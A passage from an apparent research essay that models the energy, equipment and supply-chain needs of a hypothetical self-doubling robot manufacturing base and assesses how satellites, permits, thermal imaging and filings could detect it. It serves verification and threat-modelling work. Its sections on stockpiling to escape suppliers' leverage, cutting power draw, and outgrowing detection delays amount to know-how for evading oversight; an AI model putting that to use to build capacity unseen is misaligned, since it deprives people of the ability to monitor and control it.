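Suppose the base's factories, robots and computers draw 100 MW at first, somewhat more than the 100,000-tonne base did at the start of its year. If that demand doubles every year, it passes 10 GW about two-thirds of the way through the seventh year and reaches 12.8 GW at the end of it.

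A base running on gas would buy engines with a fifth more capacity than its load, to have spares. If it ran on solar, it would buy panels and batteries, for which a plant under construction in Abu Dhabi gives realistic proportions. According to ESS News' *Masdar, EWEC announce 5 GW/19 GWh solar-plus-storage project in Abu Dhabi* (2025), the plant will combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW, and will cover 90 square kilometres of desert. Ember's design for an average day in Las Vegas uses slightly less panel and battery capacity for the same output.

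The table gives the equipment the base buys in each year, and its gas use and land at the end of the year.

| Year | Load at year's end (GW) | Engines bought (GW) | Gas use (billion cubic feet a day) | Panels bought (GW) | Batteries bought (GWh) | Land for solar (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 72 |
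| 4 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 15 | 144 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.64 | 8.3 | 30 | 288 |
| 6 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 17 | 61 | 576 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 7.7 | 2.6 | 33 | 122 | 1,152 |

The gas plant needs very little land but a lot of pipeline capacity. By the end of the seventh year, the base would need more than two and a half pipelines the size of the new one in Louisiana. If these also took 19 months to approve and build, the base would have to apply for three times the capacity it needed when it applied, because the base triples in that time.

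The solar plant would eventually cover a square 34 km on each side. Its panels would cost $47 million in the first year and $3 billion in the seventh, at the 2025 average price of $0.09 per watt reported in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. The batteries would cost several times as much as the panels. The gas plant would cost about $500 million in the first year and $32 billion in the seventh, if the $5 billion per gigawatt that Holbrook and colleagues give for data centres also applies to factories. By the seventh year, fuel would add about $4 billion a year.

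Both versions need transformers. A gas plant uses them to raise the voltage to send power across the site and to lower it again at the factories. If every megawatt passes through two transformers and each transformer handles 50 MW, the base needs four new ones in the first year and 256 in the seventh. A factory in Goldsboro, North Carolina, plans a $150 million expansion to double its output of medium-sized transformers to 420 a year, according to Industrial Info Resources. The base's seventh-year order would take 60 percent of that output.

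A solar plant needs much more electrical equipment, because at noon its panels produce several times the power that the factories use. Sungrow (2026), a Chinese manufacturer, has agreed to supply 2.6 GW of solar inverters for the Abu Dhabi plant, enough for half of its panels. In the seventh year the base would need inverters for 33 GW. If each 4 MW block of panels had its own small transformer, as is common, the base would also need about 8,000 transformers.

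### Compared with what the world makes

In February 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that by 2030 manufacturers will be able to make over 125 GW a year of gas turbines and close substitutes, such as engines and fuel cells. About 46 GW of this will come from companies that supply private power plants at data centres, according to Latitude Media. For turbines alone, BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that capacity will reach 102 GW a year by 2030, up from about 67 GW now.

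The solar industry shipped 706 GW of panels in 2025. Storage battery makers shipped 468 GWh of cells in the first half of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier (InfoLink, 2026). At that rate they would ship about 940 GWh in a year.

| Equipment | World output per year | Base's share in year 5 (percent) | Base's share in year 7 (percent) | First year the base needs more than the whole output |
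|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 706 GW | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Storage batteries | 940 GWh | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| Gas generators for private plants | 46 GW | 4 | 17 | 10 |
| All gas turbines and substitutes | 125 GW | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The last column assumes that world output stops growing, but even if it doubled, the base would catch up only a year later.

For the first four years, the base would be an ordinary customer. Its fourth-year engine order of 960 MW would be far smaller than the 5 GW of private generation that Microsoft signed up for in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Holbrook and colleagues. If the base began growing in 2027, its fourth year would be 2030, when Jefferies expects manufacturers to have at least 76 GW of uncommitted capacity.

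If the base ran on solar, its orders would stand out in the market in the fifth year, when it would buy more panels and batteries than the whole Abu Dhabi project. Masdar (2025), the state-owned company behind that project, describes it as the largest in the world. If the base ran on gas, its orders would stand out about two years later, because data centres already place very large orders. An order for 7.7 GW in the seventh year would be bigger than Microsoft's and would take about three-quarters of the annual output that the engine maker INNIO plans for 2030.

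Solar panels would be the easiest thing to keep buying. TaiyangNews puts the industry's capacity at 1,460 GW a year, twice what it ships, so manufacturers would probably welcome the business. The battery market is much tighter, and the base would need about a quarter of the world's batteries in the eighth year and half in the ninth. By then it would probably have to make its own. It would have to start building the factories a year or two earlier, when it is at around 6 to 13 GW.

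### Making panels

If the base made its own panels from the start, it would need far more of everything else. In the Abu Dhabi design, each kilowatt of steady output takes 5.2 kW of panels. If each kilowatt of panels takes 1,800 kWh to make and generates that much in a year, in line with Philipps and Warmuth's payback time, those panels take 9,360 kWh to make. A steady kilowatt delivers 8,760 kWh a year, so the plant's energy payback time for its panels is 1.07 years.

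Doubling every year then takes 0.69 × 1.07, or 74 percent, of the base's electricity and leaves 26 percent for everything else. Running 100 MW of factories would therefore take about 390 MW of supply, and all the solar figures in the first table would be nearly four times higher. In the seventh year the base would make 129 GW of panels and buy 470 GWh of batteries, half the world's battery output. In the eighth year it would need all of the world's battery output, two years sooner than if it had bought its panels.

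A shorter energy payback time would help a lot. If panels generated the energy used to make them in half a year, the figures would be only 1.6 times higher. If the base bought wafers and made the rest of each panel itself, the figures would be about 1.8 times higher.

To make panels without buying wafers, the base would have to make polysilicon, which is hard to do on a small scale. In the standard Siemens process, refiners turn crude silicon into a gas and distil it until almost no impurities remain. The gas then breaks down on hot rods, where silicon slowly builds up. Panels now take about 1.7 grams of polysilicon per watt, so the base would need about 3,500 tonnes in the first year. Large Chinese plants make around 100,000 tonnes a year, and the base wouldn't need that much until its sixth year. A smaller plant would work, but it would probably use more equipment and energy per tonne.

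The later steps of making solar panels are easier. China makes 80 percent of panels, according to Kaizuka (2026), but 92 percent of cells and 97 percent of wafers, according to Kim (2026), in *Beyond Rare Earths*. Other countries have evidently found it easiest to start with assembly, which mostly involves joining cells and sealing them behind glass. A base could do the same, but it would still depend on China for wafers.

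The machines for making cells also come mainly from China. Reuters reported that Tesla wants to be able to make 100 GW of solar equipment a year in the United States before 2028 and was looking to buy $2.9 billion of machinery from Chinese suppliers. One supplier, Suzhou Maxwell, needed export approval from China's commerce ministry. In June 2026, Kim cited a Washington Post report that Chinese authorities had told Maxwell to stop selling solar equipment to Elon Musk's companies. TaiyangNews' *Solar Trade In Focus As China & EU Weigh New Curbs* cites Chinese media reports that officials had discussed halting deliveries on orders already signed.

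In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 12 solar manufacturing technologies. The proposal would ban exports of the technology for some thin wafers, for perovskite cells and for large plants that make polysilicon in a fluidised bed, according to AsiaOne's *China proposes export controls on solar-manufacturing technologies* (2026). In a fluidised bed, silicon grains float in a stream of gas and grow as silicon settles on them, which takes less energy than the Siemens process. The proposal would restrict, but not ban, exports of several advanced cell technologies. Binder's film design would also need perovskite technology.

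ChinaTechNews' *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026) points out that China's proposed export controls don't cover finished panels. A foreign base could therefore keep buying Chinese panels but would find it harder to buy the means to make them. Analysts told Reuters that China had already restricted solar technology exports to India to preserve its dominance.

### Making engines, turbines and electrical equipment

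Gas turbines would be hard to make, mainly because of their blades. The gas that hits the first row is hotter than the melting point of the metal, so each blade has narrow air passages inside to cool it. To cast one, a foundry makes a wax model around a ceramic core shaped like the passages, then coats the wax in more ceramic. It melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy under vacuum. Then it draws the mould slowly out of the furnace, so the metal hardens from one end to the other as a single crystal. A blade with ordinary grain boundaries would gradually stretch at this temperature and fail sooner.

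Only four companies do most of this casting in the West, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by 10/12 Industry Report in *Turbine blade manufacturers to benefit from data center power surge*. In September 2026, GE Aerospace agreed to buy one of them, Consolidated Precision Products, for nearly $12 billion, The Daily Upside reports. Another, Howmet, expects its gas turbine business to double in three to five years, according to Aluminum Market Update. A base that doubled every year would grow 8- to 32-fold in that time.

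SpaceX is setting up a foundry in Bastrop, Texas, to cast its own turbine blades and vanes (the fixed blades that direct the gas). Musk says this could bring new turbines online up to 18 months sooner, but Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the claim. SpaceX also has years of experience with rocket engines, which few other companies could match.

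A base could avoid the problem by making piston engines instead. At first it would still have to buy a few hard-to-make parts, such as spark plugs, control computers and the small alloy wheels inside turbochargers, but these are light and cheap compared with the engine.

Transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that route power and isolate faults) are probably the easiest to bring in-house. A transformer is mainly a steel core with copper windings in a tank of oil, with no important moving parts, and workers do much of the winding and stacking by hand. Transformer factories are short of skilled workers as well as floor space, but a base with capable robots wouldn't have the labor shortage. Its motor factories would already use copper wire and thin steel sheets. The one unusual material is the steel for the cores, a special grade that only one company makes in the United States.

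Transformers and switchgear are also worth making early because they are scarce. Jefferies expects that they could hold up data centre power plants even when generators are available, and Holbrook and colleagues also report that the constraint is shifting from generators to electrical equipment. They estimate that moving a project's mechanical and electrical work into a factory cuts the hours licensed electricians spend on site by about 85 percent, so robots could do much of the work in a workshop.

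Inverters would be the hardest electrical equipment to make entirely on site. A base could build the cabinets, coils and cooling systems, but the power switches are silicon chips, which require a chip plant. Such a plant is simpler than one that makes AI processors, but it still needs very pure silicon, specialised gases and machines from a handful of suppliers. The base would probably keep buying these chips long after it could make the rest of the inverter.

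### Who could refuse to supply it

A base that generates its own power still depends on other companies and governments. A gas plant needs a fuel supplier, and both gas and solar plants need equipment makers. Solar plants depend especially on China. Even Abu Dhabi, with state money to spend, chose Chinese suppliers: Jinko Solar and JA Solar for panels, and CATL and Sungrow for batteries.

If a gas supplier stopped deliveries, the factories would stop as soon as the tanks were empty, whereas losing a panel or battery maker would only stop the base from growing, because the existing plant would keep running. Still, a one-year embargo on panels or batteries would leave a base that doubles annually at half the size it would have reached.

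Whether a single company could block a base's purchases by refusing to supply it depends on the product. Many companies make engines, so a base that one turned away could go to another. Private-plant manufacturers had sold only about a third of their 2029 output when Jefferies published its note. Large turbines are different, since three companies control 66 percent of the world's capacity and their queues are long. GE Vernova can choose its customers, since in one quarter of 2026 it shipped 3 GW of gas turbines and signed orders and reservations for 20 GW, according to Jaffe (2026).

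Governments can restrict many suppliers at once. In 2024 China announced a ban on most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, along with stricter checks on graphite, which is used in battery electrodes. It has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Controls on lithium battery technology, some industrial diamonds and more rare earths are suspended until 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Both extensions last only two months. A US base that made its own batteries and wafers would have to plan its growth around trade talks between the two governments.

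This supports the sceptics' view that a base can grow only as far as others let it. But their original example, the utility, is unusually powerful because a site normally has only one, while most equipment makers only need to know that the buyer can pay. MIRI's essay predicts an independent power supply and independent supply chains together, but on these figures a base could generate all its own electricity in the first year and still be buying the equipment for it many years later.

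### Buying the equipment in advance

A rich group might try to avoid the suppliers' leverage by buying everything before the growth begins. To go from 100 MW to 12.8 GW, it would need either about 15 GW of engines or about 66 GW of panels and 240 GWh of batteries. The engines equal a third of what Jefferies expects makers of private-plant equipment to produce in 2030. The panels equal about 9 percent of a year's world shipments, and the batteries about a quarter.

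Smaller stockpiles are much more realistic. The amount roughly doubles with each extra year of growth that it covers:

| Doublings covered | Load added (GW) | Engines (GW) | Or panels (GW) | And batteries (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 13 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 16 | 59 |
| 7 | 12.7 | 15 | 66 | 241 |

The engines needed for three doublings would be a normal order for a data centre. At $5 billion per gigawatt, a gas plant for three doublings would cost about $3.5 billion, while one for seven would cost more than $60 billion.

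Holbrook and colleagues report that speculators already practise a kind of stockpiling, paying deposits on gas turbines without having a site for them, and that some have resold their places in the queue at a profit. Equipment may also become easier to find. Jefferies expects data centres' generators to be sold second-hand when the centres eventually move to the grid, and BloombergNEF warns that turbine makers could end up with too much capacity if AI demand weakens. A buyer who wants to stockpile might do well to wait for a slump.

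Stockpiling ties up money that could build factories. Half of the equipment for seven doublings would sit idle until the seventh year. If the group had instead spent that money on factories that doubled every year, the factories would have grown 64-fold in six years. A stockpile therefore makes sense mainly for a group that has plenty of money and expects an embargo.

The base can't stockpile gas on this scale. At 12.8 GW, a year's fuel would fill around 240 large liquefied gas tanker ships, so the engines would depend on a supplier or a gas field. Solar panels need no fuel and keep well in storage. Batteries slowly lose capacity even in storage, and 241 GWh of batteries would fill about 60,000 trucks.

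The cheapest way to prepare would probably be to store only the parts that are hardest to make. For solar, those are the wafers and the inverters' chips. The base would need wafers for about 120 GW of panels, rather than 66 GW of finished panels, because making the rest of the panels also takes electricity. The wafers would weigh roughly 150,000 tonnes, compared with nearly 3 million for the finished panels. The base could then make the glass, frames, cables and transformers from easier-to-find materials. A base that ran on engines could also store control computers and turbocharger wheels and cast the engine blocks itself.

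Even the largest of these stockpiles would run out when the base reached 12.8 GW. The eighth doubling would take as much new equipment as the first seven combined, and by then the base's own factories would have to be able to make whatever it could no longer buy.

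## Whether energy use reveals the buildup

An electric utility knows how much power each customer uses, often hour by hour. If a base runs off-grid, nobody outside it has that record. But its generators still take up land, and its machines still give off heat. Satellites photograph most of the world's land every few days, and many governments require companies to file documents before building a power plant.

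### Heat, exhaust and land

Motors, robots and computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. Smelting is the main exception, because some of the energy is stored in the metal as chemical energy. Making a kilogram of aluminium takes 76 MJ, of which 29 MJ stay in the metal. By the same reasoning, the 100,000-tonne base would store about 30 of the 91 MW it draws in new steel, aluminium and plastics, and about 60 MW would leave the factories as heat.

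If the base ran on gas, its power plant would give off more heat than its factories would. Engines that are 40 percent efficient release 1.5 MW of heat for every megawatt of electricity, so 91 MW of power comes with another 137 MW of heat. The whole site would release about 200 MW of heat, which is roughly the average sunshine on one square kilometre of desert.

Solar panels add little heat because they catch sunlight that would otherwise have warmed the ground, but they need far more space. A solar plant like the one in Abu Dhabi would need 90 square kilometres to supply a steady gigawatt, about one and a half times the area of Manhattan. The 91 MW base would need about 8 square kilometres. Binder's plastic film would still cover about 3 square kilometres.

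### What each kind of satellite can pick out

| Satellite | What it records | Width of one pixel | Time between images | Smallest plant it can pick out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Visible and infrared light | 10 to 20 m | 5 days | Solar farm of about 0.6 MW |
| Commercial high-resolution | Visible light | 0.3 to 0.5 m | On request | Single gas turbines and large cooling fans |
| Landsat, thermal sensor | Heat | about 100 m | 16 days | Uranium plant drawing hundreds of megawatts |
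| SatVu | Heat | 3.5 m | On request | Single refineries and data centres |
| Sentinel-5P | Nitrogen dioxide | 3.5 by 5.5 km | 1 day | Clean gas plant of 1 to 4 GW |

The time between Landsat images and the figures for Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites, come from *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022), a review of how energy researchers use satellite and aerial pictures.

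The nitrogen dioxide figure is a rough calculation. By combining Sentinel-5P's measurements with wind data, researchers can detect a single source emitting around 30 grams of nitrogen oxides a second in ideal conditions, or around 110 grams in ordinary ones. With well-controlled engines, the 91 MW base would emit only 2.5 grams a second, so it would have to grow to about 1 GW to be detected in ideal conditions and about 4 GW in ordinary ones. Coal plants can emit ten or more times as much per kWh as these engines, so a coal-powered site like the Weda Bay nickel park should be easy to find.

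Thermal images have a long history in arms control. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, studied archived Landsat images of an Ohio uranium enrichment plant that used gaseous diffusion, the same power-hungry process as K-25. He concluded that for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell whether such a plant was running, as long as the sky was clear. But he found that countermeasures could defeat the method and that images at this resolution couldn't serve as proof on their own. He thought they would be most useful for deciding when to send inspectors.

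Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, found that commercial satellites could detect the warm roofs of large diffusion plants. They used declassified spy photographs to show that ordinary pictures with one-metre pixels would reveal the vapour above big cooling towers.

A robot factory's roof might be almost as easy to pick out at night. If the base's 60 MW of heat escaped through half a square kilometre of roofs, or about 50 Landsat pixels, that would be 120 watts per square metre, with no sunshine to mask it. However, a steelworks or a large bakery would also show up as a warm patch.

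Newer thermal satellites are much sharper. In December 2025, the British company SatVu published an image of a bitcoin mining company's data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the cooling systems and substations, according to Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025). In *First light, real insight* (2026), SatVu says its next satellite photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. It also says a night image showed an Australian gas export plant running at half capacity. SatVu sells these images, so it has a reason to describe them favourably, but an estimate of 50 percent is far more informative than the yes or no that Bernstein hoped for.

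Almost anyone can get satellite pictures of a site. Sentinel-2 pictures are free, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the price of commercial ones at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, a sharp picture of the 91 MW base's solar field would cost about $120. Private researchers have used such pictures to find things that governments wanted to keep quiet. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* recounts how they found two fields of missile silos under construction in China in 2021, one of them with more than 100 suspected silos.

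### Surveys of the world's solar farms

Several groups have searched the whole planet for solar panels. In *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units*, Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues (2021) trained software on examples from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, ran it on satellite images from Sentinel-2 and the sharper SPOT, and checked the results by hand. They found 68,661 sites. In their test areas, the software found 90 percent of the solar farms larger than 10,000 square metres (about 600 kW), and almost everything it marked at that size was a solar farm.

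The search covered only land within 7 km of where people live, a little under half of the total. This saved computing time but would have missed a farm deep in an empty desert.

*Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mapped 86,410 solar sites worldwide, using quarterly images from the company Planet that date back to late 2017 and have pixels 4.7 metres wide. The computing for one full search cost between $281 and $2,014, so a government or a student who had the images could afford to repeat it every quarter.

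The miss rate looks much worse. In tests, the software marked 80 percent of the area covered by panels but matched only about 20 percent of the individual sites. The missed sites were probably mostly small. The estimated total capacity was 574.5 GW below the official figure for 2023, but that figure includes panels on house roofs, which the search did not target.

TransitionZero, a group that analyses energy data, publishes a similar survey every quarter. Its *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (2026) lists 108,000 sites of at least 1 MW, totalling 1,331 GW. For Spain it gives 46 GW, while the grid operator reports about 50 GW. Spain also has 9.3 GW of small rooftop systems that the survey can't detect. If the official figure includes those, the survey overstates the capacity of the large farms by about 5 GW. Software can measure a field's area well, but it can only estimate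 how tightly the panels are packed and how efficient they are.

These surveys would very probably detect a solar-powered base. The 91 MW base would need about 550 MW of panels, roughly 900 times the size at which Kruitwagen and colleagues detected nine out of ten solar farms. But TransitionZero added about 1,535 sites in the first quarter of 2026, averaging some 55 MW each. Even at ten times that average, the base's solar field would not stand out among them unless someone asked why no power line connected it to the grid.

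### Permits, filings and orders

Documents often appear before any construction is visible. An air permit application gives the number and type of generators, and many applications also include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. A pipeline filing gives the route and the daily volume of gas, which is enough to work out the size of the power plant. Equipment orders show how much capacity a company has paid for, and land records show where it is building, although the buyer may be an unknown company.

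Cleanview read hundreds of permits and regulatory filings for the first edition of its report on private power plants. Its analysts found specific equipment deals for about two-thirds of the 46 projects they identified. Most of the press releases mentioned renewable energy, but about three-quarters of the generating equipment they could identify ran on gas. For the second edition, the analysts also bought satellite images to see which projects physically existed.

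Documents can reveal a buildup before the equipment arrives. In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* described documents in which xAI considered 40 to 90 turbines for its second Memphis data centre. The first turbines arrived across the state line in Southaven on 1 August, according to Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI*.

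However, the public record depends on local law. Mississippi exempted the trailer-mounted turbines from permitting, so the neighbours had no application to read. Some governments don't publish permits. Solar panels need no air permit, though a base's furnaces and any backup engines probably would.

Orders are more useful for identifying buyers than for locating equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors could enforce an international AI agreement, cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI for 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, but it had located the data centres for only 15 percent. A handful of manufacturers make AI chips, whereas dozens of companies make engines, motors and machine tools, and nobody keeps a comparable count of who buys them.

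### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Epoch AI combines all of these sources in its public database of large data centres. According to its *Methodology*, researchers start from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and lists that others have compiled, then look for the site in satellite images, and then search for permits. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

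Three things together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling machines on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators and a substation. The cooling machines also reveal its size, since all the electricity the chips use has to leave as heat. The researchers count the units and measure the fans, use manufacturers' data to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and then calculate:

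IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling for the building. According to a permit, 144,480 gallons of water flow through the towers each minute, which is about 212 MW of cooling by the industry's standard conversion.

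In other checks, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the known values. Epoch thinks four out of five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model gave an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

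AI data centers are some of the most closely watched buildings in the world, and many of their owners announce them in press releases. Even so, Epoch estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The gaps are mostly outside the United States and among sites below 100 MW, so a 91 MW base would fall just inside the size range where coverage is weak.

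### Counting turbines by their heat

Thermal imaging can show whether a turbine is running, which an ordinary photograph can't. In March 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center obtained aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre. In January, xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The company could have said that the others were spares, so the law centre commissioned a thermal-camera flight in April. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

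Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes how reporters used the same method in Southaven in late January 2026. They flew a drone with a thermal camera and had several experts examine the images. Of the 27 trailer-mounted turbines, 15 were running when the drone flew over, almost two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had restated that such machines need permits. Public records that Floodlight obtained showed that 18 had run at some point since November.

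Local authorities in Memphis approved 15 permanent turbines in July 2025, and ordinary satellite images were enough to check how many were in place. The Federation of American Scientists reports that analysts count the turbines by their round exhaust stacks and square air filters, and that an image from October shows 12.

These people knew where to look without access to a meter, because xAI had announced the data centre and neighbours in Southaven could hear the turbines.

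### Reading the Soviet grid

In the 1950s, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had a good idea where the Soviet Union enriched uranium but not how much it made. In gaseous diffusion, output is proportional to electricity use, so the agency set out to measure the power supply. Aerial reconnaissance was difficult. CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a proposal to fly a bomber from Iran over the Urals and ditch it next to an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The State Department had rejected the proposal by the end of 1949.

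Economists at the agency estimated how much electricity a region generated and subtracted what its ordinary industry and towns would use. Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for the electricity company in Boston, tried to trace the transmission lines instead. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recalls that in August 1958 Reeves showed him a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room of the Urals power network. A diagram on the wall showed the whole system, but the censors had taped over the names and meters.

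Reeves worked out the diagram piece by piece:

1. He recognised one long panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm, because its lines joined up as they did in a diagram he had seen in a Soviet trade journal.
2. Soviet publications had reported which new high-voltage lines ran from that station and where they went, so he could name the panels at the other ends.
3. He guessed that certain dots stood for generators. A British delegation had visited two of the power stations in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the dots.
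4. A book for the 40th anniversary of electric power in the Urals gave the length of a line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. He measured that distance along the railway and arrived at the enrichment plant, well short of the city.
5. From the lines and power stations that fed the plant, he calculated how much power it could be receiving.

By his own count, he used 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Pictures from spy balloons showed where power lines cut through the forest. In April 1959 he estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane three months later showed that his estimate was about 10 percent too high.

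According to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, the Soviet Union began building the site in 1946 or 1947, so the first reliable figure for its power supply came about twelve years after construction began. Reeves also needed a shared grid that Soviet engineers wrote about in trade journals. A modern off-grid base wouldn't appear on a grid diagram, but its entire power plant would be visible, and analysts could estimate its output from the number of engines or the area of the panels.

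### A weapons plant that uses little power

Gas centrifuges made this method nearly useless for uranium. They need roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity that diffusion does for the same output. A centrifuge plant as productive as the one Reeves measured would draw about 18 MW instead of 900, which is within the range of many ordinary factories.

The Soviet Union began replacing its diffusion machines with centrifuges at a site in the Urals in the early 1960s and kept the change secret until the late 1980s. Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz was revealed in 2002 by an opposition group, not by its electricity use.

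A self-expanding base is unlikely to get such a leap in efficiency, because steelmaking and smelting are already too close to the thermodynamic minimum. Buying metals and plastics instead of making them would reduce its power draw more, from 91 MW to about 24 MW, which is close to that of the hypothetical centrifuge plant. The smelters' heat would then be released at the suppliers' sites.

### Finding the site and knowing its purpose

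Koopmanschap and Barten report that software by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a set of satellite images and missed all four below that size. This worked because a 10 MW data centre can fit in about 2,000 square metres and still need large cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small.

From above, a robot manufacturing base would look like a group of metalworking plants beside a power station, so satellite images might not reveal its purpose. Even for data centres, which are easier to identify, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to show which ones run AI.

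The size of the load would do little to identify the base either. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They average 75 MW each, not far below the base's 91 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip plants also run day and night. An inspector with every utility's records would still have many sites to visit.

Images are also easier to interpret in hindsight. A picture from 3 May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists could identify them as the start of a 100 MW data centre only because the developer announced the project that October. Announcements aren't reliable either. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete, but a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

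Watching a base for longer would give some clues to its purpose. An ordinary factory ships out about as much as it takes in, but at a base that kept its output, full lorries would arrive and leave mostly empty. The base would also have few cars in its car park and, most importantly, would keep growing. Weiqiao and the nickel parks grew quickly too, but they sold their aluminium and nickel, and their customers knew them. No published survey looks for these signs, and a fast-growing company with automated plants would also show several of them.

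Going off-grid changes who has evidence of a factory's energy use. A grid-connected factory is an ordinary building with a substation, and the utility knows its consumption to the kilowatt-hour but normally keeps that private. An off-grid factory has no utility record, but anyone with a satellite picture can find its solar field of several square kilometres or its row of engines with a gas pipeline. The site could still go unnoticed, because nobody has to check the pictures the way a utility has to read the meter to send its bill. Officials may also end up relying on the owner for consumption figures, as they did with Weiqiao.

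Satellites could still detect a base connected to the grid, and an off-grid base would still generate paperwork. In most countries, a base above about 100 MW that makes its own power would leave plenty of evidence that it exists. Evidence of its purpose would mostly have to come from suppliers, neighbours, inspectors and anyone who worked there.

### Discovery against doubling

A delay in detection matters more when the base grows faster. If the base doubles every D months and outsiders take t months to find it, it will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/D) by then.

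| Way of finding out | Delay | Growth if the base doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next Sentinel-2 picture, in clear weather | 5 days | 1 percent | 12 percent |
| TransitionZero's quarterly survey | up to 4 months | 26 percent | 16-fold |
| Thermal images in Southaven, after the first turbines arrived | 6 months | 41 percent | 64-fold |
| Thermal images in Memphis, after the data centre opened | 10 months | 78 percent | about 1,000-fold |
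| Reeves's estimate, after construction began | 12 years | about 4,000-fold | not meaningful |

The Memphis and Southaven delays are the time until somebody could prove that the turbines were running. People knew about both sites earlier.

If the base doubles every year, observers have plenty of time to detect it. A solar farm becomes detectable at around 10,000 square metres, enough to supply a steady load of about 0.1 MW. A base that started at that size would need ten doublings, or ten years, to reach 100 MW, and surveys would pick up its growth long before then. Construction is also visible before a plant produces power. The dates that Kruitwagen and colleagues estimated from satellite images came about two months before official operating dates, and a 162 MW group of solar plants in Spain took 14 months to build.

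With a monthly doubling, the same ten doublings take ten months. By the time a quarterly survey listing the base at 6 MW was published, the base could already have passed 90 MW. Weekly pictures would still be frequent enough to track the growth, but only if someone was examining that site.

A base that doubles quickly would also be much easier to spot than a slower one of the same size. A 100,000-tonne base would need 1.1 GW to double in a month. Supplying that from solar would take around 100 square kilometres of today's panels. Supplying it from gas would raise the base's nitrogen dioxide emissions to about the lowest level that satellites can detect.

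Delays can also continue after a buildup is discovered. In Southaven, 15 months passed between the first turbines and the ruling that the lawsuit could go ahead. Over those 15 months, a base that started at 100 MW and doubled every month would reach more than 3,000 GW, about the world's average electricity use, though it would run out of equipment to buy long before that.
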